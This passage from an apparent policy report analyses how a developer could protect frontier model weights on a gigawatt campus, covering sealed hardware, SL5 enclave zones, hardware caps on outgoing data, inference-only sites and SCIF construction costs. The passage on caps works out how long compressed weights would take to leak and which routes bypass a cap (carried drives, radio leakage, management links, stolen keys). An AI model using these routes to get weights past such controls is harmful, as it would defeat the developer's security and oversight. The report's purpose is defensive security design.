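Gekker and colleagues describe a more radical design, the secure weight module, a sealed unit that stores a model and does all its computation inside. It builds on RAND's idea of an HSM-like device for weights. The unit would have no operating system, no general-purpose instructions and no command to export the weights. It would accept inputs and return outputs through a minimal interface. Gekker and colleagues point out that even the best confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights. A simpler device would leave less to attack, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its critical parts behave as intended.

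Nobody has built a full module, and Gekker and colleagues expect one to be several years from production. It would need a new accelerator and tamper resistance beyond current standards, which leading firms estimate would take between 18 months and four years to develop. It would also need an interface that limits what the model's outputs reveal, because an attacker with enough outputs can train another model to imitate the original. The agenda's experts ranked the module eighth in importance.

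The module as proposed could not train a model, because its weights would sit in a write-once store and training rewrites every weight at each step. Reinforcement learning would be awkward too, because the machines generating outputs often need new weights. A version for training would have to let weights change, exchange gradients with thousands of other modules and export checkpoints, and each of those functions would remove some of the simplicity that makes the module attractive. The module is better suited to running a finished model in a place the developer does not fully control.

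### Sealed hardware still breaks

A technician can repair an ordinary server by opening it, but a sealed enclosure erases its contents if opened, even by a technician. The developer can replace the whole unit, design it to survive failures, or create an authorized way to open it, which an attacker could try to imitate.

If 5 percent of accelerators needed replacement each year, an illustrative figure, the reference campus would lose about 54 a day. If each accelerator had its own sealed enclosure, technicians could swap units without seeing inside them, but the vault's custodians would have to enroll each new unit's identity key. With rack-sized enclosures, fewer than 3 percent of racks would go a year without an accelerator failure. Keeping eight accelerators in each rack as spares would let about 99 percent of racks run for a year without an accelerator replacement, but would idle 11 percent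 of the campus's accelerators. Switches, pumps and power supplies also fail.

Spares also work better in some networks than in others. In NVIDIA's racks, every accelerator connects through central switches, so a spare can replace a failed one fairly easily. Google's TPUs connect to their neighbors in a grid, and Petrie and Aarne note that a single failure there causes routing problems.

False alarms would be another burden. If each of 396,000 enclosures wrongly detected tampering once in a hundred years, the campus would have about 11 false alarms a day. Each would erase part of a running model, and security staff would have to investigate it. After a while they might stop taking the alarms seriously, which a patient attacker could exploit.

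A failed accelerator would be safer to send away if it were sealed and had erased its keys, since a thief could do little with it. But the manufacturer would have less evidence of why it failed, and the developer would have to be sure that the erasure had worked on a broken device.

### How far could the guards withdraw?

The answer depends on whether the chip is one a developer can buy today or one that can resist attack by a state. The table compares how each holds up against an intruder who wants the weights.

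| Route | Current confidential computing | Accelerator sealed against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked server software | Much harder | Blocked, if the accelerator controls its own isolation |
| Tapped link between machines | Blocked where the link is encrypted | Blocked |
| Device attached to server memory | Demonstrated attacks | Blocked, if the accelerator does not rely on the CPU |
| Opening the accelerator | Out of scope | Secrets erased |
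| Stray emissions | May remain | May remain without shielding |
| Insiders who approve keys or code | Open | Open |

With current hardware, the developer cannot safely withdraw any of the guards around the racks. Its guarantees fail against someone who can install a cheap device unobserved, and *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centers resist these attacks better. Encryption is still worth having inside a guarded hall, because an intruder with a few seconds at a network cable would get nothing useful. To get anything useful, the intruder would need enough time to open a server and attach equipment, and guards and cameras are much more likely to catch someone doing that.

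A sealed accelerator that worked would let technicians without the highest clearance handle racks. It would also let an ordinary commercial hall house the machines, provided that shielding in the enclosure contained their emissions. The developer would still need state-level protection for the vault, for the people and systems that sign code, and for the machines that decide which accelerators may join a run. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that confidential computing does not fix vulnerabilities in the approved software or stop a building's operator from shutting the work down. The campus would therefore still need some guards to keep it running, even if a thief could learn nothing from its machines.

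The developer would also depend more heavily on the manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection, and campus guards would not notice. A state that could not get into the data halls might target the manufacturer instead, as in the Crypto AG case.

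## Can the guarded enclave be one part of the campus?

Until someone can seal an accelerator well enough to keep out a state attacker, guards have to surround every machine that computes with plaintext weights. Those machines may be only part of a campus, because a developer also runs weaker models, tests ideas on small ones and prepares data. A compute enclave gives the strongest protection to the machines that use the most valuable weights and relaxes some of that protection elsewhere. In its list of controls, RAND recommends the general principle of separating the systems that process weights from the rest. How much of the campus the enclave can leave out depends on what the developer is doing with the model.

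### The SL5 draft's three zones

The most detailed public design is the SL5 draft, whose latest numbered version, 0.1, came out in March 2026. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, lists a talk by Thiergart on the draft as a new "overlay", a set of additions to NIST's existing catalog of security controls (NIST, 2026).

The design by Thiergart and colleagues starts with the SL5 Network, an air-gapped network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The developer would use it for model development, training and internal deployment. It can join several sites, including city offices, over encrypted links. Within it are the Weight Enclaves, separate networks for "covered models", which are the models the developer has decided need SL5 protection. Training, fine-tuning, inference (running a finished model) and interpretability research (studying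 how a model works internally) all take place inside an enclave because they need the weights themselves.

Everything with no network path to protected information falls outside the SL5 Network, in what the draft calls Black Zones.

| | Weight Enclave | Rest of the SL5 Network | Black Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Anything that reads covered weights | Experiments, code development, weaker models | Public services, work on public data |
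| Building | Red Zone, with shielded racks | Red Zone | No special construction |
| Software | Tested and signed code only | Unreviewed code allowed in confined machines | The developer's choice |
| Outgoing data | Hardware cap | Only to other parts of the SL5 Network | Internet allowed |

The draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so an engineer who usually fixes a program by editing and rerunning it would have to submit each change for testing and signing. The rest of the SL5 Network is partly meant to reduce this burden. Researchers, and AI models doing research, can try out unreviewed code there on machines with limited privileges and submit only the versions they want to run on the covered model.

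The middle column of the table largely determines the cost. The whole SL5 Network must lie in Red Zones, which follow construction rules for secret facilities, and only staff with the highest clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Moving a rack out of the Weight Enclave but keeping it on the SL5 Network saves the cost of shielding it and lets researchers work faster, but the developer still pays for the walls and the guards. To save on those, the developer has to take the work off the air-gapped network.

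### When training fills the campus

A full pretraining run on the reference campus has about 390 replicas and puts plaintext weights in practically all of the 5,500 racks. Under the draft's rules, all of those racks belong in the Weight Enclave, so the enclave covers practically the whole campus and the developer has to harden all of it.

Confining the run to a small part of the campus is unrealistic. A run that takes three months on the whole campus would take about two and a half years on a tenth of it, and a competitor using its whole campus would finish long before then.

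A developer might instead pretrain in ordinary halls and move the model into an enclave for post-training, on the grounds that the pretrained model is not yet capable enough to count as covered. That would protect what post-training added. But pretraining is often the most expensive part of the work, and a thief who stole the pretrained weights could do the post-training elsewhere. The weights might also spend weeks in hundreds of unguarded rows before the developer's tests showed that the model had crossed the threshold.

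The developer therefore has to size the enclave for the largest run it will ever want to protect. Thiergart and colleagues focus on buildings and other measures that take years to prepare, because these can't be added at short notice. If the developer plans to pretrain even one covered model across the campus, every hall needs Red Zone construction from the start, even though the enclave may need only a building or two for the rest of the year.

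The draft also requires each Weight Enclave to stay in a single physical facility, which could mean one building or a whole campus. If it means a building, the draft rules out full-campus pretraining, because it prohibits separate enclaves from connecting directly over a network. The campus reading is more plausible, since the draft also sets rules for protecting enclave traffic between buildings. A later version should specify which is meant, because no other definition in the draft affects a gigawatt training run as much.

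Training across several campuses is harder because any transfer above an enclave's outgoing limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange gradients this way once a day. A full set of gradients for the reference model is 4 terabytes, which fits on one drive, but at 20 seconds a step, each site would take 4,320 steps between exchanges, 43 times as many as in the earlier low-communication example. The draft asks for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to replace couriers.

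### Rack, room or building?

The draft leaves open whether a Weight Enclave needs a rack, a room or a building to itself. The choice affects how much of the campus the developer can leave outside the enclave, and the best option differs between inference and training.

Rack-level isolation works well for inference. A reference rack has enough memory for several copies of the model, so it can answer requests without exchanging weights or gradients with its neighbors. Each rack could have its own shielding, locked door and low-bandwidth outbound connection, and the next rack could do unrelated work.

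Training does not fit that pattern, because each replica spans more than 14 racks and exchanges gradients with the other replicas. At about 8 gigabytes per accelerator in a 20-second step, that exchange alone sends 29 gigabytes a second out of each rack. Tightly limiting the bandwidth out of each rack would stop the run, so the boundary has to go around all the racks that train together.

A room suits a post-training run of moderate size, although it would share power, cooling and fire suppression with whatever is next door. A separate building is easier to defend, since the developer can control the ground around it and reduce the number of pipes and cables that pass through its walls. But the developer would have to commit a very large block of capacity to it. If the reference campus had 18 buildings, like New Carlisle at a gigawatt, each would hold about 306 racks.

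The sensible approach is probably to isolate whole buildings for training and rooms or racks for inference. The room around an isolated rack is still in a Red Zone, so isolating racks limits what an intruder can reach but doesn't make the building cheaper.

### A cap on outgoing data

The physical boundary keeps people out. To stop a hacked machine from sending the weights away, the draft adds a hardware limit on how fast data can leave each enclave. Prompts, code and training data can still enter quickly. The limit has to be in hardware because an attacker who controlled the enclave's software could switch off a software limit. A simple version would be a cable whose electronics cannot transmit faster than the limit.

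This defense does not depend on knowing how the attacker got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data center, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes over its network. The reference model has 4 terabytes of weights, which would take about 370 days to leave at 1 megabit a second.

A thief would compress the weights before uploading them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) counts upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defenses, but the limit has to be based on the size of the smallest usable copy, which may be far smaller than the developer's file. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the reference model to 1 terabyte, which a thief could upload in 93 days.

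| Copy of the reference model | Size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At RAND's 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 4 TB | 370 days | 37 days | 6.7 years |
| 8 bits per weight | 2 TB | 185 days | 19 days | 3.3 years |
| 4 bits per weight | 1 TB | 93 days | 9 days | 20 months |
| 1 bit per weight, if it still worked | 250 GB | 23 days | 2 days | 5 months |

A cap of 1 megabit a second is too loose to rely on alone against a state. The most capable attackers RAND describes can spend years on one operation, so the developer could reasonably fear 93 days of undetected access. To keep the 1-terabyte copy from leaking in full for five years, the cap would have to be about 51 kilobits a second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem. The developer could set a looser cap if it expected the model to be outdated sooner, or trusted its monitoring to catch a slow leak. The draft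 sets no figure and lists the right threshold as an open question.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also considers making weights harder to compress and using "moving target" defenses. A moving target defense could work like the changing matrices in Pluralis Research's scheme, forcing a slow thief to finish between changes or start again.

### When the outputs are as large as the weights

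The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this condition and say that a developer who cannot meet it needs other controls.

Pretraining easily meets this requirement. People monitoring a run need measurements such as the model's error, and a thousand 4-byte measurements per step come to only 200 bytes a second. At that rate, sending the weights out would take more than 600 years. Engineers would need far more data to diagnose faults, but they could examine it inside the enclave.

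Running the finished model is much harder to fit under a cap on outgoing data. Suppose the developer has 100,000 AI agents (copies of the model working on separate tasks) doing research, and each writes 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token. Together they produce 20 megabytes (160 megabits) a second. An outgoing link fast enough for that text could also carry the full 4 terabytes of weights in 2.3 days, or a compressed 1-terabyte copy in 14 hours.

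Most of the text does not need to leave the enclave. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or having the covered model write only high-level plans for weaker models outside to carry out. If the developer sent out only one token in 20 and compressed those tokens fourfold, the flow would fall to 2 megabits a second. The 4-bit copy would then take 46 days to leave instead of 14 hours, which is still a short time for a state.

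*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a more drastic version. The strongest model would only answer questions from a weaker "gateway" model, under a strict bit limit, and the gateway would write the full text. A thousand-token answer is about 32,000 bits before compression, so replacing it with ten yes-or-no answers would cut the strong model's output by a factor of 3,200. Users would get less of the strong model's ability, probably least on work where the weaker model could not produce the right questions. The approach seems better suited to checking or correcting a draft than to long original research.

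The problem also gets worse as the developer runs more agents. A million agents would need ten times the outgoing bandwidth of 100,000, but the weights would stay the same size. The developer could divide the agents among ten enclaves with a separate cap on each, so that a thief inside one would still have only 2 megabits a second. This helps less if all ten run the same software, since one flaw might let the thief into all of them and the thief could then send a different tenth of the model out of each.

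### What the cap does not stop

A cap on network traffic does not stop a person from carrying out hardware. A 30-terabyte drive could hold seven copies of the reference model and fit in a coat pocket. The enclave still needs searches at the door, control over every drive and failed part, and two-person rules inside. Radio leakage also bypasses the cap, which is one reason the draft requires shielded racks in enclaves even though the surrounding building is already shielded.

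The cap also doesn't stop small secrets from leaving, since a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send at 1 megabit a second. This is a problem for the storage vault, which lets the developer keep encrypted checkpoints in an ordinary data center. A thief who had already copied those files would need only the key, so the cap would not protect them. A developer that relies on the cap should also keep the encrypted checkpoints of covered models inside the boundary, or ensure that no machine connected to the exit ever handles their keys.

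The cap also has to cover every network connection out of the enclave. Servers usually have a second network for remote management, and cooling and power equipment often has its own connections. A fast link on any of these would make the limit on the main connection pointless.

Other checks can make the permitted traffic harder to misuse. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends supplementing its method of verifying the model's work with a "one-in-one-out" rule, which requires every outgoing message to match an incoming request. The rule would stop a hacked machine from sending data unprompted. An accomplice who could submit requests might still receive pieces of the weights hidden in the answers, so the paper pairs the rule with identity checks on users and traffic monitoring.

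### RAND's inference-only sites

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 4, 2026) proposes a much more restricted compute enclave, a purpose-built SL5 facility that runs trained models and does no training. Its weights and software stay fixed, and few people can enter.

The design divides the site into strictly separated partitions and connects them with data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction. One example is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. A service can receive requests over one such link and send answers over another. An attacker who slips a malicious request through the incoming link gets no reply over that link, which makes it much harder to explore the system step by step.

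Diodes alone would not keep the weights inside, because the outgoing link could carry weights as easily as answers. Messages between partitions follow formally verified protocols, meaning engineers have proved mathematically that the protocols behave as specified. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of error that testing might miss, but it covers only what the engineers specified, so they also have to specify correctly what an answer may contain.

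RAND applies the same restraint from the overall concept down to the circuits, including only the features that the site needs. Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides on protecting an AI data center against a state: custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries, minimal staff on site and a service that can tolerate delays. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited upside. That is a fair criticism of the SL5 draft, which adds controls to an existing catalog and keeps the enclave flexible enough for training. But a developer needs that flexibility to train new models, because training code changes constantly.

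Inference suits a small, rigid site because copies of a finished model do not need to communicate with each other, so a handful of racks can provide a complete service. Twenty reference racks would draw less than 4 megawatts and hold 90 8-bit copies of the model, each on 16 accelerators. The same racks would take about 69 years to do the pretraining that the full campus could do in three months.

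An inference site also needs to move the weights only once, when it loads them. The developer can then block large transfers between machines, a measure that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* recommends alongside upload limits. The same restriction would stop training, where the weights or gradients have to cross the network at every step. Failures also matter less than in training, because the other machines can continue without a broken one, and the operator can wait to repair it until several have failed.

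RAND recommends these sites only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for general use. A commercial assistant has to search the web, use other companies' software and receive frequent updates. An intelligence analyst working with secret documents often has no internet access anyway, and may accept an older model in return for better protection. Emergency services are less likely to accept the delays in Comer and Young's design, so a site for them would need higher availability.

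RAND judged in 2024 that no organization could yet reach SL5, but it now says that proven technologies are enough to build such a site. This claim covers only running a finished model under tight restrictions, and does not imply that anyone could train a frontier model at the same level. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

### How large would the enclave be?

The estimates below use the reference model and campus. They rest on illustrative assumptions about each workload, and a real developer's figures could be several times higher or lower.

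Pretraining occupies all the accelerators. For post-training, the developer uses reinforcement learning with 20 training replicas of 1,024 accelerators each and 1,200 generating groups of 16, for a total of 39,680 accelerators. For internal research, it runs the 100,000 agents from the earlier example. An 8-bit copy of the model leaves 2.6 terabytes free in a group of 16 accelerators. If each agent needs 10 gigabytes of working memory, each group can support about 250 agents, so the developer needs 400 groups.

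| Workload | Racks in the enclave | Share of the campus | Approximate space | Flow that must leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining | 5,500 | About 100% | All 18 buildings | Very small |
| Post-training run | 551 | 10% | 2 buildings | 12 Mbit/s, with code tests outside |
| Internal research | 89 | 1.6% | A third of a building | 2 Mbit/s, after trimming and compression |

An enclave for everything except pretraining would thus need about an eighth of the campus, while one that also covered pretraining would need all of it. The need for outgoing data, shown in the last column, follows almost the opposite order. Pretraining needs the most space but sends out very little data, so a strict cap is little burden to the developer. The smaller workloads are easier to enclose but must send out more data.

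The share for internal research is the least certain because it grows in proportion to the number of agents. A million agents would need 889 racks, or 16 percent of the campus. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to increasingly get a frontier model's value from internal research rather than customers, so a developer that built an enclave for 100,000 agents could soon outgrow it.

### What could stay outside?

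Work can happen outside the Weight Enclave if it doesn't read covered weights, but it can happen outside the Red Zones only if it has no network path to any protected information. Many tasks meet only the first condition.

Serving an older or weaker model to the public passes both, and so does collecting public data and sorting it with a weaker model. The developer can do either in a Black Zone, in ordinary halls with an internet connection. The sorted data can then enter the SL5 Network through a staging area, where the draft requires the developer to screen all outside data for hidden attacks. On a campus that uses most of its capacity to serve weaker models, a guarded enclave could be a small part of the site.

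Testing a new training method on a small model is a less clear case. The method may be worth stealing even if the model is not, and the draft treats research that would help others build a comparable model as an asset to protect. Such experiments can run outside the Weight Enclave but would normally stay in a Red Zone. A developer that cares only about protecting the weights can move the experiments to a Black Zone and save the cost of construction.

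None of the zones is well suited to selling access to a covered model. The machines that run it must be in a Weight Enclave on a network with no outside connections, so customers cannot reach it over the internet. A developer following the draft would have to sell a weaker model or accept less protection for the copies that serve the public.

Developers often have a strong model write training text for a smaller one, and if the strong model is covered, this can also bring work back into the enclave. A trillion tokens of this text is about 4 terabytes, as much as the reference model's weights, and would take the same 370 days to send out at 1 megabit a second. Compression would shorten that, but the developer would probably train the smaller model inside the enclave or send the text out on encrypted drives. If it used drives, guards would have to make sure they contained text and not weights.

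### What reinforcement learning does to the split

Reinforcement learning makes a small enclave harder to design because the trainer, the generating machines and the test environments constantly exchange data. The developer cannot put the trainer and the generating machines in separate enclaves, since a full update of 4 terabytes would take a year to cross a boundary limited to 1 megabit per second. Sending only the changed weights, about 40 gigabytes, would still take 3.7 days.

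The test environments create a different conflict because a model that is learning to program has to run the code it writes, but the enclave accepts only tested and signed code. Nobody can review millions of new programs first, so Thiergart and colleagues place experiments written by covered models on confined machines elsewhere on the SL5 Network, which means every program has to pass through the cap.

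In the post-training example, the 1,200 generating groups could make 300,000 attempts at once. At 50 tokens a second each, they would produce 480 megabits of text a second. If a tenth of that were programs and commands for the test machines, and compression reduced it fourfold, the enclave would need to send out 12 megabits a second. At that speed, a thief could steal the 4-bit copy of the model in about eight days. Attempts that spend much of their time waiting for results would produce less text, but the developer would still find it hard to return to a cap of 1 megabit a second.

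One solution is to build the test machines next to the enclave, in a separate compartment with no weights and no connection to the rest of the SL5 Network. Code could flow into this compartment quickly, but only a narrow link would lead further out, so a thief who sent the weights into the compartment would face a second limit on sending them out. The compartment would need the same guards and searches as the enclave because it could hold a stolen copy of the model. The draft would also need an exception to its rules for the fast link. Test machines add to the guarded area, but many of them need only ordinary processors, not accelerators.

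The conflict is milder for tasks that a fixed program can grade. A signed program inside the enclave can check the answer to a mathematics problem or verify a formal proof, so almost nothing has to leave the enclave. Learning to browse the web is the hardest case, because an air-gapped network can't reach the web. The developer would have to copy websites into the network, imitate them in software, or do that part of the training on a model it was willing to protect less.

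## What would it take to harden a whole gigawatt campus?

To pretrain a covered model across the whole campus, a developer would have to build every accelerator hall as a Red Zone. The SL5 draft adapts its Red Zone rules from the US government's standard for rooms that handle secret intelligence. Much of that standard concerns offices, where the secrets are papers and conversations, so several of its rules need rethinking for a building with 300 racks, 56 megawatts of heat to remove and technicians at work every day.

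### Walls, floor and ceiling

The government calls such a room a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 705, requires US intelligence agencies to process, store, use and discuss their most sensitive intelligence only inside an accredited SCIF. They cannot lock the files in a vault at night and work on them in an ordinary room by day. A developer that kept its stored weights in a guarded vault but trained in commercial data halls would be doing much the same thing.

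Thiergart and colleagues want the walls, floor and ceiling of Red Zones to have no gaps or windows. The walls can be fairly light. The basic wall in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) is three layers of wallboard on metal studs, with insulation to muffle sound. Stronger versions add steel mesh or plywood. Under the specification, these stronger walls are expected to provide five minutes of protection against forced entry at overseas sites.

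A concrete or brick wall of equal strength also qualifies, so the outer walls of many data centers would meet the standard. Their roofs may not, because the ceiling has to be as strong as the walls and large commercial buildings often have light steel roofs. A developer could afford to build a small storage room as a vault, with eight inches of reinforced concrete on every side. Walls around a whole hall mostly delay intruders until guards arrive.

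### Pipes, ducts and power lines

Accelerator halls need much larger vent and duct openings than offices do. The specification requires steel bars or grilles across any such opening larger than 96 square inches, unless it measures less than six inches in one direction.

Each of the reference campus's 18 buildings must remove about 56 megawatts of heat. If the cooling water warms by 10°C and flows at 2.5 meters a second, the pipes need a total cross-section of about 830 square inches in each direction. That is one pipe almost three feet wide, or nine that each stay under 96 square inches. Someone might crawl through a pipe that workers had drained for maintenance, though not through one full of water. A heat exchanger at the wall would avoid this because heat would cross the boundary through channels far too narrow for a person.

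Metal pipes can also carry stray signals out of the building. The specification recommends grounding the pipe or inserting a nonconductive section. It also recommends a single entry point for power, which conflicts with the common practice of giving a data center two separate feeds. Thiergart and colleagues add power conditioning to keep anyone from working out what the machines are doing from small variations on the supply line.

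Shared cooling and power cause more trouble when only part of the campus is a Red Zone. Pipes and cables that serve other areas need special approval to run through a SCIF, so a developer that hardened one hall might have to reroute the utilities for neighboring halls. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression. Hardening the whole campus makes this easier because every building on the shared system has the same protection.

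### Shielding against stray signals

Commercial builders have little experience with emission shielding. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that widely used security standards rarely recommend sufficient emission controls for unclassified sites.

The SL5 draft calls for radio shielding around the Red Zone and additional metal enclosures around racks that process covered models. The enclosures must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. This figure comes from a National Security Agency specification for shielded rooms. *In Compliance Magazine* notes that the construction methods recommended in ICD 705 do not reach the same radio performance, so the walls alone would not be enough.

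Even small gaps matter at that level. Air has to enter through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes, because a tube blocks radio waves longer than about 1.7 times its diameter. Waves at 10 gigahertz are 3 centimeters long, so each tube must be less than 1.8 centimeters wide. A technician who opens the enclosure to replace one part also removes the shielding from the machines still running inside, leaving only the walls to contain their signals. The draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels, which matters a great deal to a developer that has to buy 5,500 enclosures.

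Government practice is also moving toward heavier shielding. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) describe a 2025 revision of ICD 705 as the largest change to SCIF standards in 15 years. They say that shielding must now be part of the walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs will need a complete rebuild.

The draft also bans wireless devices from Red Zones. Technicians would have to leave their phones outside and use wired diagnostic tools, and the temperature and leak sensors in the halls would need cables.

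### Alarms and guards

Guards have 15 minutes to answer an alarm if all the secret material in an empty room is locked in approved safes. If material is left out in the open, Thiergart and colleagues put the limit at five minutes. Running accelerators cannot be locked in a safe, so a data hall would presumably fall under the five-minute rule.

The 2021 specification is more lenient than the draft. It allows 15 minutes even for open storage if there is another layer of security outside, such as a fence with controlled gates, which any large AI campus could have.

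Five minutes is the better limit for weights. A solid-state drive that writes 5 gigabytes a second could record 1.5 terabytes in five minutes and 4.5 terabytes in 15. An intruder who could read the reference model's 4 terabytes of weights could therefore copy all of them in 15 minutes but less than half in five. An intruder with several drives could work faster, so guards should not count on having even five minutes.

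Distance need not be a problem for guards. If New Carlisle's 1,200 acres formed a square, it would be nearly two miles from corner to corner. Guards at the center could drive to any building in about two minutes, though they would still have to get inside it.

Motion sensors are less useful in a hall where people work day and night, because staff arm them only when the last person leaves. While technicians are at work, the developer depends on cameras and on people watching each other. The specification also allows the sensors no more than one false alarm per zone in 30 days.

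### Technicians and the two-person rule

Under the SL5 draft, only people with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including engineers from the chip manufacturer, must be escorted continuously by someone with that clearance. Every entrance also needs a mantrap, a vestibule with two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following an authorized person in. Racks arrive through loading doors, so some mantraps would have to be large enough for a rack.

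Ordinary data centers are much more open. Shah and Feldman (2026) write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that short-term contractors often swap servers during routine maintenance and could plant surveillance equipment or install altered parts. They are describing colocation sites, where several companies rent space in one building. A single-tenant campus avoids the risk of a hostile co-tenant but still needs constant repairs.

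At the earlier illustrative failure rate of 5 percent a year, the reference campus would replace 54 accelerators a day, or three per building. If an equal number of other parts also failed, and each repair took two people two hours, the campus would need 432 hours of cleared labor a day, or about 90 full-time technicians.

Slower repairs would reduce the campus's output only slightly. If searches and escorts added an hour to each accelerator repair, and a replica of 1,024 accelerators stood idle for that hour, the campus would lose about 0.6 percent of its output. With spare machines ready to take over, it would lose almost nothing.

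### Building and retrofitting

More outsiders enter the site during construction than at any other time. The closest precedent for a fully hardened data center is the National Security Agency's site in Utah, which the agency planned as a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), according to Data Center Knowledge. NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) reports that a senator at the ceremony predicted 5,000 to 10,000 construction jobs but only 100 to 200 permanent ones.

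Under the 2021 specification, US companies should do the work with US citizens, though they may also use permanent residents. Before a contract is awarded, the site's security manager has to write a plan that can include identity checks, vehicle inspections and random searches. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) warns that citizenship and clearance rules limit the supply of contractors and can raise prices.

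A gigawatt campus may also be under construction for years after its first halls open. If a developer put a single guarded perimeter around a partly built site like New Carlisle, thousands of construction workers would be inside it, next to running machines. The developer would do better to keep the unfinished part outside the perimeter and extend the perimeter as each building opens.

Adding the protection later is harder still. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that building security features in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting them, and is sometimes the only option. Stolley and colleagues say that retrofitting a SCIF may cost more than rebuilding it, and that nobody can use the space during the work.

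Leaving an AI building idle is expensive. Epoch AI's cost estimate for New Carlisle works out to about $2.2 billion per building. If that investment lasts five years, closing one building for six months wastes about $220 million, nearly as much as the highest estimate below for hardening it.

Official approval adds to the delay. Stolley and colleagues say accrediting a government SCIF takes 12 to 18 months. Under the SL5 draft, the developer's own chief security officer would approve the site, which would be quicker. But Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether a company's approval of its own building gives meaningful assurance.

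### Storage room, single hall or whole campus?

The cost of a larger boundary depends on more than its floor area:

| Grows with | Requirements | Amount on the reference campus |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | Floors, ceilings, room shielding, motion sensors | 3.6 to 4 million square feet |
| Power and racks | Pipe and cable openings, shielded racks, repairs | 1 gigawatt, 5,500 racks |
| Entrances | Mantraps, door alarms, entrance guards | 36 working entrances, plus emergency exits |
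| People | Vetting, escorts, monitoring | Hundreds to thousands |

The amount of shielding depends more on floor area than on wall length. A square, single-story building of 200,000 square feet with a 30-foot ceiling has about 54,000 square feet of wall, but 400,000 square feet of floor and ceiling combined. Joining several halls into one large Red Zone would therefore save little on shielding, though it would reduce the number of entrances.

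The comparison below uses these assumptions:

- The storage room covers 1,000 square feet, and one hall is one of 18 equal buildings.
- Construction costs $350 to $1,000 per square foot, the range in Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. Plante Moran gives about $500 for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones, so the storage room is priced at $1,000 to $2,000.
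- A shielded rack enclosure costs $100,000, which is a guess.
- Five employees fill one round-the-clock position. The storage room has two people on duty. The single hall has two guards at the entrance, two technicians and four people ready to respond to alarms. The campus has two guards at each building, ten responders and the 90 technicians.
- The higher staffing figures scale up the Utah site's 200 permanent employees in proportion to its power, which Channel Daily News gives as 65 megawatts.

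| | Storage room | One hall | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1,000 sq ft | 200,000 to 222,000 sq ft | 3.6 to 4 million sq ft |
| Working entrances | 1 | 2 | 36 |
| Cleared staff | About 10 | 40 to 170 | 320 to 3,100 |
| Secure construction | $1 million to $2 million | $70 million to $220 million | $1.3 billion to $4 billion |
| Shielded racks | None | $31 million | $550 million |

The construction figures probably overstate the extra cost, because published SCIF prices appear to include ordinary building work that the developer would pay for anyway. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts from the price of a normal office and adds separate factors for construction and security labor. But an accelerator hall needs far more power and cooling than an office, and its openings are harder to shield.

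The Utah site provides a rough check on the added cost of hardening. It cost $1.2 billion in 2011 for a million square feet, or $1,200 per square foot, including power and cooling equipment. Jacobs, which designed the site, gives a larger area of 1.45 million square feet in *Delivering resilient data center infrastructure to support Utah’s growing digital economy*, which lowers the figure to about $830. Both figures cover a complete hardened facility without its computers, so hardening alone seems unlikely to add more than $1,000 per square foot.

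Construction and shielded racks for the whole campus would cost between $1.8 billion and $4.6 billion. That is 5 to 12 percent of the $39.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for New Carlisle. A campus full of NVIDIA's chips would probably cost more than one with Amazon's own, so security would be a smaller share of the total.

Staff add to this every year. If each cleared employee costs $200,000 a year, the campus would spend $0.3 billion to $3.1 billion on them over five years, bringing the total to 5 to 19 percent of the cost of the campus. That is expensive, but a company that can buy a gigawatt of accelerators can afford it. By comparison, the 10 percent slowdown measured for confidential computing would waste about $4 billion worth of the campus.

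The developer could save much of the construction cost by building Red Zones only around the rooms that contain racks. At the Utah site, 100,000 of the million square feet were data halls, and the rest held support equipment and offices. At the same proportion, the reference campus would need about 400,000 square feet of Red Zone, which would cost $140 million to $400 million. Chillers and generators would stay outside the shielding but inside the fence, and the people who maintain them would not need the highest clearance. But more pipes and cables would have to cross the shielded walls.

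### The case for guarding everything

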